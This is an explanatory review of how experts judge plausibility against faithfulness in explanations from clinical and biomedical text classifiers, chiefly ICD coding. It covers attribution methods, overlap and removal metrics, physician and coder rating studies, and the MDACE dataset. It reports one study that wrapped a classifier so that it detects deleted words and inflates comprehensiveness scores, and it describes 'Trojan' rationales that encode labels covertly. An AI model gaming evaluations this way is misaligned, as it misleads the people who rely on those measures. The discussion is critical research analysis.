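# Medical experts' judgements of plausibility in explanations of clinical and biomedical text classifiers

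## Plausible explanations and faithful explanations

Clinical and biomedical text classifiers are programs that assign labels to medical writing, such as a diagnosis to a hospital note, a tumour type to a pathology report, or an outcome to an article about a drug trial. A typical task is ICD coding. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, and the hospital translates it into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which it uses for records and billing. I10, for instance, stands for essential hypertension. The codes help determine how much the hospital is paid, and choosing them by hand takes expertise and detailed, country-specific rule books (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, *The Anatomy of Evidence*, 2025).

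A classifier for this task takes the whole summary as input and gives every code a score between 0 and 1. Each code whose score passes a threshold goes on the record, so one summary can receive a dozen codes. The classifiers that do this well are neural networks with many parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a patient got I10. Developers therefore add an explanation, usually by highlighting words in the summary. For I10, the words "severe hypertension" are highlighted next to the code, and a professional coder can check them quickly.

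A highlight like that may mean that the words justify the code or that they drove the classifier's score. A coder can verify the first claim by reading the patient's record, but medical knowledge can't settle the second, because it is a claim about the software. Beckh and colleagues use "evidence" and "explanation" interchangeably, and coding offices also treat the two readings as one. Most of the difficulty in judging explanations comes from cases where the words that justify the code differ from the words that drove the score.

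### Forms of explanation

Text models split their input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most explanations start from an attribution, which scores how much each token contributed to the output. Methods differ in how they calculate these scores.

Many models produce attention weights without extra computation. An attention layer multiplies each token's internal representation by a weight and passes on the sum. A large weight on a word does not necessarily mean that the word mattered, because earlier layers have already mixed information from neighbouring words into each token, and the weight may reflect the influence of one of those words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) give this mixing as the likely reason why attention weights do not in general explain predictions faithfully. Their benchmark, *ERASER*, consists of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages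 that support each label.

Gradient attributions measure how much the output would change if a token's numerical representation changed very slightly. Input×Gradient multiplies that sensitivity by the representation. Integrated Gradients averages the sensitivity along a path from an empty baseline to the real input. Some methods are hybrids. For example, AttInGrad multiplies attention weights by Input×Gradient scores, and Beckh and colleagues used it for ICD coding.

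LIME and SHAP need no access to the inside of the model. LIME makes many variants of a text with words missing, records the model's score for each variant, and fits a simple model to the results; the simple model's weights become the attribution. SHAP also describes the output as a base value plus one contribution per word:

h(z′) = β₀ + β₁z′₁ + β₂z′₂ + … + β_M z′_M

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent, and βᵢ is that word's contribution. SHAP sets the contributions with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Transparent AI* that LIME's contributions need not add up to the model's actual output. Shapley values do add up, but the computation needed to calculate them exactly grows exponentially with the number of words, so they have to be approximated for a discharge summary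 of 2,000 words.

An extracted rationale is a passage of the input offered as the reason for a label. In a select-then-predict system, a selector picks the passage and a predictor assigns the label from it. Because the predictor has no other input, researchers commonly treat such rationales as faithful by construction.

The last form is free text, such as a sentence stating that the software assigned heart failure because the echocardiogram was abnormal. If developers train a separate generator on explanations that people wrote, its output will resemble those explanations, but nothing will tie it to the classifier. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, makes more modest use of free text, using a language model only to put finished attribution scores into words. The resulting text can be no more faithful than the scores, but it is at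 least based on them.

### What plausible means, and what faithful means

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) states that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct. Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies the model, so the two will diverge on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg think the useful question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

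Plausibility is itself ambiguous, as an invented note helps to show. Suppose a discharge summary contains this passage: "Transferred from Northfield Hospital with worsening breathlessness. Echocardiogram showed reduced ejection fraction. Furosemide started." The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and furosemide is a drug that clears excess fluid. The classifier assigns heart failure, and an expert asked to mark the evidence marks "reduced ejection fraction".

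A highlight on "breathlessness" and "furosemide" shares no word with the expert's marking, yet many physicians would accept it because both fit heart failure. A highlight on "ejection fraction" alone shares two of the three marked words but should persuade nobody, because every echocardiogram report includes an ejection fraction and most are normal. Agreement with the evidence an expert would mark is therefore different from the power to convince.

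Studies often define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is but measure it as agreement with experts. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) describes it as how convincing an explanation is to people, and observes that researchers usually quantify it by how well the explanation's location or scores match a reference. In medical imaging, *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, defines it as alignment with the expert's ground truth. Either usage is workable, but it matters which one a study's procedure measures. Asking physicians to rate snippets of text measures how convincing the snippets are, while asking coders to mark evidence and counting its overlap with the explanation measures agreement.

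### The four combinations

An explanation can be plausible or not, and faithful or not, which makes four cases. Both properties vary by degree, but the consequences are clearest at the extremes.

If the heart-failure score depends on the phrase "reduced ejection fraction" and the explanation highlights that phrase, the explanation is both plausible and faithful. A physician who agrees with it has learned something true about both the record and the software.

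If an explanation highlights "reduced ejection fraction" while the classifier's score depends on something else, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, warn that such an explanation may deceive users into believing that a model follows a rationale it does not. This can happen even if nobody meant to deceive them. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case when an explanation has to be faithful. Their example is a judge who mistakes a plausible account of a reoffending prediction for the real one. A physician in the same position has no cue that anything is wrong. Experiments are needed to find out how often this leads to worse decisions.

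An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose Northfield Hospital refers mostly heart-failure patients. The hospital's name then predicts the heart-failure code in the training data, and a classifier can learn to depend on it. If it does, a faithful explanation will highlight "Northfield Hospital". No physician would consider the name a reason to assign the code, but the highlight is especially useful to whoever decides whether the software is safe to install.

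Some faithful explanations are implausible in a less helpful way. Jacovi and Goldberg describe "Trojan" explanations, in which the highlight in a select-then-predict system carries information in a way no reader would guess. The selector might highlight words near the start of the text for one label and near the end for another, and the predictor could then recover the label from the positions while ignoring the words. To see whether this could happen, they trained a separate classifier on the positions of the highlighted words alone. On film reviews, where guessing scores 50%, it recovered one system's decisions 69% of the time. As they note, this does not prove that the predictor used the positions, but it does undermine the idea that faithfulness by construction is enough, because a reader can know which words the predictor received and still misunderstand how it used them.

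Lastly, an explanation may be neither plausible nor faithful, such as one that highlights commas and stray words unrelated to the score. Few people will believe it, which limits the damage, but it may lead a physician to stop trusting a sound output.

### Why plausibility cannot test faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that expert approval should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's workings, since if they understood the workings they would not need the explanation. Expert markings are also unsuitable as a test, because they record what a model ought to use. When the model assigns a mistaken code, a faithful explanation should show the bad reason behind it, and a comparison with expert evidence would lower the explanation's score for doing so.

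Testing whether people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with the more plausible-looking highlights, and their accuracy would rise, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its prediction.

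Training on human highlights can make matters worse. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a film review that mentions the history of Iran and says the writer was disappointed by the film's length. If "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data than "disappointed" is, a selector trained to imitate human highlights can infer "negative" from "Iran" and then pass along "disappointed", the word a person would have marked. The same could happen in a medical classifier with "Northfield" in place of "Iran" and "ejection fraction" in place of "disappointed". A physician would find this harder to detect as the selector became better at imitating human highlights.

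People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do with plausibility. Jin and colleagues recommend against using it to evaluate or optimise explanations. They grant that plausible explanations can improve users' understanding and their trust in a particular decision, but argue that pursuing plausibility produces more misleading explanations and erodes trust in the system as a whole. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, call plausibility important though not indispensable, because a faithful account of a genomic model does not help clinicians if they cannot follow it. The disagreement depends largely on how explanations are used. A coder who reads every highlighted passage and checks it against the rules can benefit from a highlight that is merely good evidence, but someone who relies on highlights to decide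 which summaries to skip needs to know what the score depends on.

### Measuring overlap and removal

An explanation's agreement with an expert is measured by counting tokens. Let E be the set of tokens the expert marked and H the set the explanation highlighted.

precision = (tokens in both E and H) / (tokens in H)

recall = (tokens in both E and H) / (tokens in E)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

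intersection over union = (tokens in both E and H) / (tokens in E or H or both)

Precision falls when the highlight includes words the expert did not mark, recall falls when it misses words the expert marked, and F1 is high only if both are high. DeYoung and colleagues apply intersection over union to whole passages and count a match only when the score exceeds 0.5. They chose partial credit over exact matching because one extra token prevents an exact match but usually doesn't change the meaning.

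These measures are coarse for ICD coding because the evidence is very short. Passages marked by professional coders average about two tokens in the data that Beckh and colleagues analysed. A highlight that catches one token of a two-token passage has an F1 of 0.67 and an intersection over union of exactly 0.5, which narrowly fails to count as a match. Beckh and colleagues add that such scores are useful for ranking methods but mean little to a coder, who often only needs to be directed to the right part of a long document.

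Researchers usually measure faithfulness by altering the text, without using expert judgements. Here m(x) is the model's score for a label on the full text x, and r is the rationale.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in score when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept. If the rationale drove the output, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. This confuses people, since a low "sufficiency" means that the words do suffice. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024) does this, so a fall of 0.50 appears there as −0.50. All sufficiency values below are falls in score.

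Applying these formulas to attributions requires first turning the token scores into a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring tokens, as many as people mark on average in that dataset. They also offer a version that removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averages the results.

### One note, two highlights

In the invented summary from earlier, suppose each word is one token and the classifier gives heart failure a score of 0.90. One explanation method highlights "breathlessness", "ejection", "fraction" and "furosemide". Another highlights the name of the referring hospital. As before, the expert has marked "reduced ejection fraction".

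| | Four clinical words | Hospital's name |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0 |
| Recall | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Intersection over union | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0 |
| Score after removing the highlight | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Score with only the highlight | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.02 |

A clinician can learn from the precision that the expert would have chosen two of the four highlighted words, and from the recall that the highlight omits one word the expert marked. The F1 of 0.57 combines these facts but does not show the important one, which is that the missing word is "reduced", the word that turns a routine measurement into a finding. The intersection over union is 0.40, too low to count as a match in ERASER. In practice the highlight would still be useful to a coder, who would see "reduced" right beside it.

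The removal scores measure how much the classifier relies on the highlighted words. When all four clinical words are deleted, the classifier still gives heart failure a score of 0.85, so its score hardly depends on them. When only those words are kept, the score drops to 0.40, so they are not enough to produce the original score either. A physician who approved this highlight would be right that the words are evidence of heart failure in the patient, but wrong to think they explain the classifier's score.

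The reverse is true of the hospital's name. Its F1 of 0 means that the highlight is useless as evidence of heart failure, but the classifier's score falls to 0.30 without the name and stays at 0.88 with the name alone. A patient sent from Northfield with a broken wrist could well receive a heart-failure code, and a patient with real heart failure from somewhere else could miss one. A researcher who measured only overlap would prefer the four clinical words and miss the classifier's reliance on the hospital's name.

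Agreement with people and faithfulness can also diverge on real data. One of the ERASER datasets consists of articles on randomised controlled trials, and the task is to infer whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with the marked evidence by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over every possible cut-off for the token scores. Attention scored 0.506, gradients 0.016 and randomly assigned scores 0.014. On comprehensiveness, however, attention scored −0.002, about the same as random scores at −0.001, while gradients scored 0.046. By these measures, the method that agreed best with people was no more faithful than chance. This evidence is only suggestive, because the classifier performed poorly on the task, with an F1 of 0.429, and the differences in comprehensiveness are small.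 The pattern also varied between datasets. On film reviews, attention agreed better with people and LIME was more comprehensive, but on a dataset of claims to verify, LIME beat attention on both measures. Agreement and faithfulness sometimes coincide, but the agreement score alone does not show when they do.

Removal scores also have weaknesses. A discharge summary may state the same diagnosis three times, so deleting one mention may change little even if the model uses all three. Cut-up text also looks unlike anything in the training data. The invented figures show a trace of this effect. The four clinical words alone score 0.40, while the whole note without the hospital's name scores only 0.30, although it still contains those words. A text's score is not a sum of fixed amounts per word, and part of any fall may occur because the remaining text is unusual.

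Hsia and colleagues showed that this strangeness can be exploited to inflate comprehensiveness scores. They wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detects whether words have been removed from a text. The program passed intact reviews to the ordinary classifier. When the rationale had been removed, it set the predicted label's score to zero. Predictions on intact reviews and the highlights did not change, but comprehensiveness for attention-based highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Dhaini and colleagues use softer versions of both measures, which perturb tokens partially instead of deleting them, because earlier work had found complete removal inaccurate. If nobody has tuned a coding system against the measure, a fall of 0.60 when a hospital's name is removed is still good reason to investigate. A gap of a few hundredths between two explanation methods is much weaker evidence that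 one is more faithful than the other.

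## A physician rates text snippets offered as reasons for diagnosis codes

In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked a physician to read short snippets from discharge summaries and select those that explained a diagnosis code. Expert rating of explanations in ICD coding largely began with this study. Later researchers reused its classifier, its method of extracting snippets and the physician's ratings.

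The classifier, CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification), was trained on 47,724 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified American hospital records. Each summary has roughly 16 codes, out of about 8,900 different codes across the summaries.

### How CAML arrives at a snippet

A standard convolutional network condenses the whole summary into one vector and predicts every code from it. Mullenbach and colleagues suspected that the evidence for a code is often in one short passage, and that the passage differs from code to code. CAML therefore builds a separate vector for each code.

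It first turns each window of ten neighbouring words into a vector hₙ, where n is the window's position. Each code ℓ has its own learned vector u_ℓ, and CAML compares that vector with every window to get attention weights:

α_ℓ,n = exp(u_ℓ · hₙ) / Σₘ exp(u_ℓ · hₘ)

The weights for a code are positive and add up to 1. CAML uses them to average the windows, then converts the average into a score between 0 and 1:

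score_ℓ = σ(β_ℓ · Σₙ α_ℓ,n hₙ + b_ℓ)

Here β_ℓ is a vector of prediction weights, b_ℓ is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

To explain a code, Mullenbach and colleagues extracted a four-word phrase at the position with the largest attention weight. They thought a human reader would pick out a phrase of about that length. They added five words on either side for context, so the physician read 14 words in all.

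These phrases may not be the most influential ones in the prediction, although Mullenbach and colleagues describe them that way. Window n contributes α_ℓ,n × (β_ℓ · hₙ) to the sum inside σ, so its influence depends on both factors. Suppose one window has an attention weight of 0.6 and a second factor of 0.5, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a second factor of 4. The first contributes 0.3 and the second 1.2, but the snippet would come from the first because its attention weight is higher. A removal test could have shown how often this happens, but the study didn't include one.

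### One physician, four methods

The physician compared CAML's snippets with those of three other methods. A plain convolutional network (CNN) took its snippet from the position that supplied its most heavily weighted features. Logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed coefficient for each code, used the phrase whose coefficients had the highest total. The third method, which used no classifier, searched the summary for the four-word phrase most similar to the code's official description, counting rare words more heavily than common ones.

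Mullenbach and colleagues drew 100 predicted codes at random. For each, the physician saw the code, its description and the four snippets, but not the names of the methods that produced them. He selected every snippet that he felt adequately explained the code, and could mark a snippet "highly informative" if it stood out from the others.

| Method | Informative (of 100) | Highly informative (of 100) | Classifier's F1 on code prediction |
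|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to code description | 48 | 20 | no classifier |
| CAML | 46 | 22 | 0.539 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 | 0.272 |
| CNN | 36 | 13 | 0.419 |

For the code "Foreign body in main bronchus", CAML's snippet reported a large mucus plug seen during bronchoscopy, and the physician marked it highly informative. Description matching picked out text from a sentence about helping the patient's body maintain blood pressure, because it contained the word "body". For "Systolic heart failure, unspecified", the physician did not select CAML's snippet about a leaking mitral valve. He preferred logistic regression's snippet, which included the words "systolic dysfunction with ef of seen on recent echo". The number after "of", the ejection fraction, was missing because the software deletes any token without letters before processing a summary.

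The physician accepted fewer than half of CAML's snippets, so the abstract's claim that the attention mechanism identifies meaningful explanations "for each code assignment" is too strong. He may have rejected some snippets because the predicted code was wrong, in which case the summary may have contained no text that could justify it. The study does not separate correct predictions from mistaken ones.

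### What the description baseline shows

The most important result is description matching's score of 48. This method uses no classifier, yet its snippets satisfied the physician about as often as those chosen using CAML's attention weights. Its two-point lead over CAML is too small to be meaningful, since with 100 codes each score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

Even if CAML had been retrained on scrambled labels and assigned codes for absurd reasons, description matching would return the same phrase for the same summary and code, and the physician would have no reason to rate it differently. A method that provides no information about the classifier can therefore score 48, so CAML's score of 46 doesn't show that its snippets provide any. They may well be more faithful than the matched phrases, but we can't tell from the ratings. This is a concrete example of the problem with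 testing faithfulness by expert approval, which Jacovi and Goldberg argued against two years later.

Mullenbach and colleagues point out that the baseline, description matching, had an "unfair" advantage because they dropped the cases in which no phrase in the summary shared a word with the code's description. These cases made up about 12% of all pairs of summary and code in the test set. If description matching had failed on that share of the sample, its score would have been about 42. CAML might then have scored higher, but the physician would still have approved nearly as many snippets chosen by a method with no access to the classifier.

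Matched phrases may also often happen to be faithful. Human coders look for words that fit a code's description, and a classifier trained on their codes may learn to use the same words. Testing this would require deleting the matched phrases and measuring how the classifier's score changes.

The ratings are still useful because the physician judged whether a snippet justified a code, which is what a coder needs to know when checking one. For that purpose, simple matching did about as well as neural attention on codes whose description shares words with the summary. The ratings also did not follow accuracy, since the physician accepted fewer snippets from the CNN than from logistic regression, even though the CNN predicted codes much better.

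### Reusing the ratings without the physician

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze wanted to compare a new method with the ones the physician had rated. In *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2022), they trained a simple "student" model to imitate a complex "teacher". The main teacher was DR-CAML, a variant of CAML from the 2018 study that pulls each code's prediction weights towards a vector computed from the code's description. This is intended to help with rare codes. The student, called a proxy in the first version of the work in 2021, is a set of linear regressions, one per code. It is trained to reproduce DR-CAML's scores, not to predict the codes the hospital assigned. Each word has one fixed weight per code, so anyone can see how much each word contributes to the student's scores.

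The teacher, DR-CAML, may not rely on the same words as its student. On new summaries, the student's scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with DR-CAML's, compared with 0.04 for logistic regression trained on the hospital's codes. The student matched DR-CAML's code assignments less closely, with an F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.35 for logistic regression. Even perfect agreement would not show that student and teacher rely on the same words. If every patient from the invented Northfield Hospital took furosemide, a teacher could use the hospital's name and its student the drug, and their scores would match. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that the student and teacher agree on a prediction before using the student to explain the teacher, but this would catch only some of the failures.

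Wood-Doughty and colleagues needed the physician's ratings to compare plausibility, and Mullenbach and colleagues shared them. But the file did not record which method had produced each snippet, or which summary it came from. Wood-Doughty and colleagues could identify the summary from the text in all but one of the 100 cases, and they dropped that one. They then rebuilt or retrained the other methods and credited each with whichever of the rated snippets it weighted most heavily. In six of the 99 cases, they credited a snippet to more methods than had originally produced it. CAML also reproduced poorly, as the released version reached an F1 of 0.298 on code prediction, compared with the published 0.539.

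The scores changed even though the physician's ratings had not. CAML rose from 46 to 54, the CNN from 36 to 46, and logistic regression from 41 to 43, while description matching stayed at 48. CAML now led description matching by six points instead of trailing it by two. The published scores deserve more trust, since Mullenbach and colleagues still knew which method was which, but a two-point difference is too small to be reliable after this kind of damage.

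The reanalysis helps clarify whether the "informative" column in the 2018 results includes the highly informative snippets. It almost certainly does, because the column averages 43% and Wood-Doughty and colleagues report that the physician gave 45% of the snippets one of the two marks. If the two columns were separate, the total would be 61%.

The student's own snippets still had no ratings. Because the physician had judged the original snippets against one another, Wood-Doughty and colleagues could not simply add one more to each set, so they trained a classifier to predict his ratings. The classifier is a logistic regression that takes 200 numbers representing the snippet and another 200 representing the code's description. When they held out one snippet at a time, its predictions matched the physician's ratings for 67.2% of snippets, with an AUC of 0.726. (The AUC is the chance that the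 classifier scores a randomly chosen informative snippet above an uninformative one; 0.5 is chance level.) However, the training data in that test included his ratings of the other snippets for the same code. When they held out all four snippets for a code, agreement fell to 60.6% and the AUC to 0.640. Labelling every snippet uninformative would have matched his ratings about 55% of the time.

The design has a deeper flaw, which follows from its formula:

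log-odds of "informative" = w₁ · snippet + w₂ · description + constant

The score includes no term that connects the snippet to the code, so of any two snippets, the same one always scores higher, whichever code they are supposed to explain. The published examples support this. For "Aneurysm of other visceral artery", a list of bile-duct stents and bowel and kidney operations scored 0.57, while a snippet naming an aneurysm-like bulge in the liver's artery scored 0.55. The mucus-plug snippet that the physician had marked highly informative scored 0.38, below the cut-off of 0.45, although it was in the training data.

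The next table compares the real and simulated physicians on the snippets the real one rated. The simulated scores come from the version that held out all the snippets for a code.

| Method | Real physician, published (of 100) | Real physician, reconstructed (of 99) | Simulated physician (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 54 | 47 |
| Similarity to code description | 48 | 48 | 41 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 43 | 47 |
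| CNN | 36 | 46 | 51 |

The simulated physician ranked the CNN first and description matching last, although the real physician had liked the CNN's snippets least in the published results.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues then used the simulated physician to score new snippets from every method. The student came first, with 52 of 99 snippets counted as informative against 48 for DR-CAML. To account for the simulated physician's uncertainty, they also replaced the cut-off with a random verdict for each snippet, drawn according to its predicted probability, and repeated this 1,000 times. The student's score ranged from 34 to 54 in 95% of the draws and DR-CAML's from 34 to 53. DR-CAML came first in 22% of the draws and the student in 19%. Wood-Doughty and colleagues call the methods "essentially indistinguishable", but conclude that the student's explanations are at least comparably plausible. The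 95% ranges are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the simulated physician's probabilities were correct.

### Professional coders and lay annotators

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, again used human raters and gave them far more to read. Their classifier, RAC, also uses attention for each code. They compared snippets chosen by RAC's attention weights with snippets chosen by a linear model trained to imitate RAC, an approach adapted from Wood-Doughty and colleagues. Each snippet was again a four-word phrase with five words on either side.

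Two groups rated both snippets for each of 3,813 codes that both models had predicted. One group was two people with no medical coding experience, and the other was six certified coders. They rated each snippet "highly informative", "informative" or "irrelevant" without knowing which method had produced it.

| Snippets from | Lay annotators: highly informative | Lay annotators: either level | Coders: highly informative | Coders: either level |
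|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 43.3% | 79.75% | 33.6% | 62.34% |
| Linear student | 22.7% | 57.25% | 3.8% | 9.36% |

Both groups preferred attention, but the lay annotators judged the linear student's snippets usable more than half the time, while the coders rejected over 90% of them. The coders' ratings also cast doubt on the earlier finding, based on a simulated physician, that a linear student and its attention-based teacher were about equally plausible. Kim and colleagues did not refute that finding directly, because the two students had different teachers and somewhat different training. Still, ratings from six working coders on 3,813 codes are much better evidence than predictions extrapolated from one physician's ratings on 99.

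The groups also disagreed about which snippets were good. For each label, Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between the two groups' sets of snippets by intersection over union. For attention snippets, the overlap was 39.2% for "highly informative" and 18.5% for "informative". The second figure implies that the groups shared about 390 "informative" snippets. If they had assigned that label at random, at the same rates, they would have shared about 400. The groups therefore had no common understanding of "informative", the middle level, but had some of "highly informative". Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the lay annotators' lack of medical knowledge. That is plausible, but they report no figure for agreement within either group, only that managers supervised the work to keep it consistent, so it is unknown how much two coders would have differed.

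Kim and colleagues' instructions also defined a snippet as "informative" if the rater thought it adequately explained the code, or if it was related to the code's description or close to it in meaning. RAC computes its attention weights by comparing the text with a vector built from that same description, so a high rating for its snippets is partly a result of this definition. Kim and colleagues did not include a description-matching baseline, which could have shown how much the definition contributed to the rating.

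Another problem is that a coder could approve a snippet because of words that the method had not selected. In one sample question, the code is for dental caries. The attention method's four-word phrase is "and right heart catheterization", which has nothing to do with teeth, but the five words of context after it end in "multiple dental extractions". The student's phrase is about abdominal surgery, and again the dental extractions appear only in the context.

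### Single raters and side-by-side judgements

Mullenbach and colleagues had only one physician rate the snippets, so they cannot tell how far his ratings reflect the snippets and how far his own taste. Taste mattered a great deal in *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), in which five pathologists and three clinicians rated explanatory texts written by language models. On a scale where 1 means that ratings depend only on the text, the reliability of a single rater was at best 0.138 among the pathologists and 0.226 among the clinicians. Averaging over each group raised the best values to 0.444 and 0.466. These figures may not carry over to ICD coding, since free text is probably harder to rate consistently than a 14-word snippet. Still, they are low enough that a single rater should not decide between methods a few points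 apart.

When a physician rates snippets side by side, the physician's strictness and the difficulty of the code affect every method, so the comparison between methods stays fair. But the scores are meaningful only within that set, because a mediocre snippet can look highly informative next to three bad ones. The linear student in Kim and colleagues' study may have scored lower because each of its snippets was rated beside one from attention. Marking evidence spans in the summary itself avoids this drawback, since researchers can compare any later method with the same marks.

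Raters can also show a clear overall preference that is unreliable on individual items. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) had clinicians compare two written explanations of a model's output on 50 items, though the models used patient measurements over time rather than text. The majority preferred one method's reasoning on 39 items and the other's on 4. Yet chance-corrected agreement on individual items was only 0.04, where 0 is the level expected by chance. This figure understates how often the clinicians agreed, because chance-corrected measures tend to be low when most votes go the same way. The clinicians also judged which explanation was more faithful, and their vote was tied on 42 of the 50 items, as one would expect if people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation.

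### Language models in the physician's place

Anyone simulating an expert today would use a large language model, which can read a snippet and a code together. The simulated physician of 2022 could not do this in any useful sense. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used language models to grade medical output. The median rate of agreement with experts was 83% in the 13 studies that reported one.

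That figure depends heavily on which experts the model has to match. In one of the studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A judge can also fail on altered material. Li and colleagues cite a model whose chance-corrected agreement with people on medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when the concepts were perturbed. Using several models does not necessarily help. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four language-model judges were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians.

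Most of these judges graded answers or summaries, not a classifier's reasons. A closer parallel is *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), which asked language models to judge rationales for a classifier of human-rights cases and compared their judgements with a legal expert's. Agreement was mostly no better than fair, and with 30 documents the estimates were too uncertain to rely on.

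For ICD coding, *From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to screen evidence spans for training, rejecting any that did not support their code. A span also had to contain the details that distinguish its code from neighbouring ones, such as the body part or whether the condition is acute.

Zhang and colleagues' criterion, "plausibility", concerns only whether a span supports a code, which is the right question for selecting training material. But a language model that perfectly reproduced the 2018 physician's ratings would also give description matching 48 out of 100, and could tell no better than he could which snippets had anything to do with the classifier.

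## Professional coders mark the evidence for each code

As an alternative to rating snippets, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) released *MDACE*, the first public dataset of medical records with evidence spans marked for each code. They point out that coding software has to show the text supporting each billing code, but before *MDACE* researchers could only present examples that looked reasonable.

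### Sufficient evidence and complete evidence

MDACE consists of MIMIC-III hospital records that four professional coders recoded in two teams. The Inpatient team coded hospital stays, and the Profee ("professional fee") team coded the work that doctors bill for. Both teams assigned ICD diagnosis codes, but under different rules.

Coders normally stop looking once they have found enough support for a code, even if equally good passages appear further down. Cheng and colleagues let the Inpatient team work this way, so its marks are *sufficient* evidence. They asked the Profee team to mark *complete* evidence, meaning every passage that supports a code. This takes much longer, and the Profee team finished only 52 of the 302 admissions.

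| | Inpatient team | Profee team |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence marked | sufficient | complete |
| Admissions | 302 | 52 |
| Evidence spans | 3,934 | 5,563 |
| Codes per admission | 11.3 | 31.4 |
| Spans per admission | 13.0 | 107.0 |
| Average span length, in tokens | 2.18 | 1.96 |
| Agreement before discussion | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after discussion | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The Inpatient team marked about 1.2 spans per code and the Profee team about 3.4. If a summary mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked only the first mention, a highlight on the second counts as an error, even though it is just as useful to a reader. The studies described below still score explanations against the Inpatient marks. Discharge summaries, the usual input to coding classifiers, contain 87% of the Inpatient marks and 28.5% of the Profee marks.

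The coders worked from scratch in ICD-10, the current version of the codes, and could consult the hospital's original codes afterwards. The Inpatient team confirmed only 45% of the originals. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because many admissions lack the operative notes needed to code procedures and because coding guidelines have changed. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, object that the resulting mix of codes differs too much from the one classifiers train on, and that the marks are too sparse.

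### How far the coders agree

Before the main work began, the two coders in each team independently marked the same three charts. Cheng and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The α was 0.53 for the Inpatient team and 0.24 for the Profee team. The coders then went through their differences, and a supervisor settled any that remained. The later values of 0.97 and 0.96 show that the coders could reconcile their marks, but not that two coders working alone would produce the same ones.

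Many of the differences were harmless. For the cardiac arrest code, one coder marked "Asystole" in the discharge summary and the other marked "cardiac arrest" in a physician's note, and both were right. Cheng and colleagues think such cases should count as agreement. Other differences were substantive. One Profee coder lacked experience and sometimes chose the wrong code, and the coders differed over whether to code symptoms.

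Beckh and colleagues compared the two teams' marks. If the Profee marks were complete, they should contain the Inpatient marks for the same code in the same note. The teams had 118 notes in common, and only 331 of the 1,602 codes in those notes were identical. The Profee marks contained the Inpatient marks for just 55 of these 331 codes, or 17%.

Different coding rules can explain why the teams chose different codes, but not why they marked different evidence for the same code. Some of the mismatch may be trivial. A strict subset test fails if the Inpatient coder marked "bilateral pleural effusions" and the Profee coder marked only "effusions", and Cheng and colleagues report that coders sometimes left out such modifiers. They also say the Profee team may have found most, but not all, of the evidence in long records. Neither team's marks include all the valid evidence, so a highlight that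 misses them may still match what another professional would have marked.

### AttInGrad and training on marked evidence

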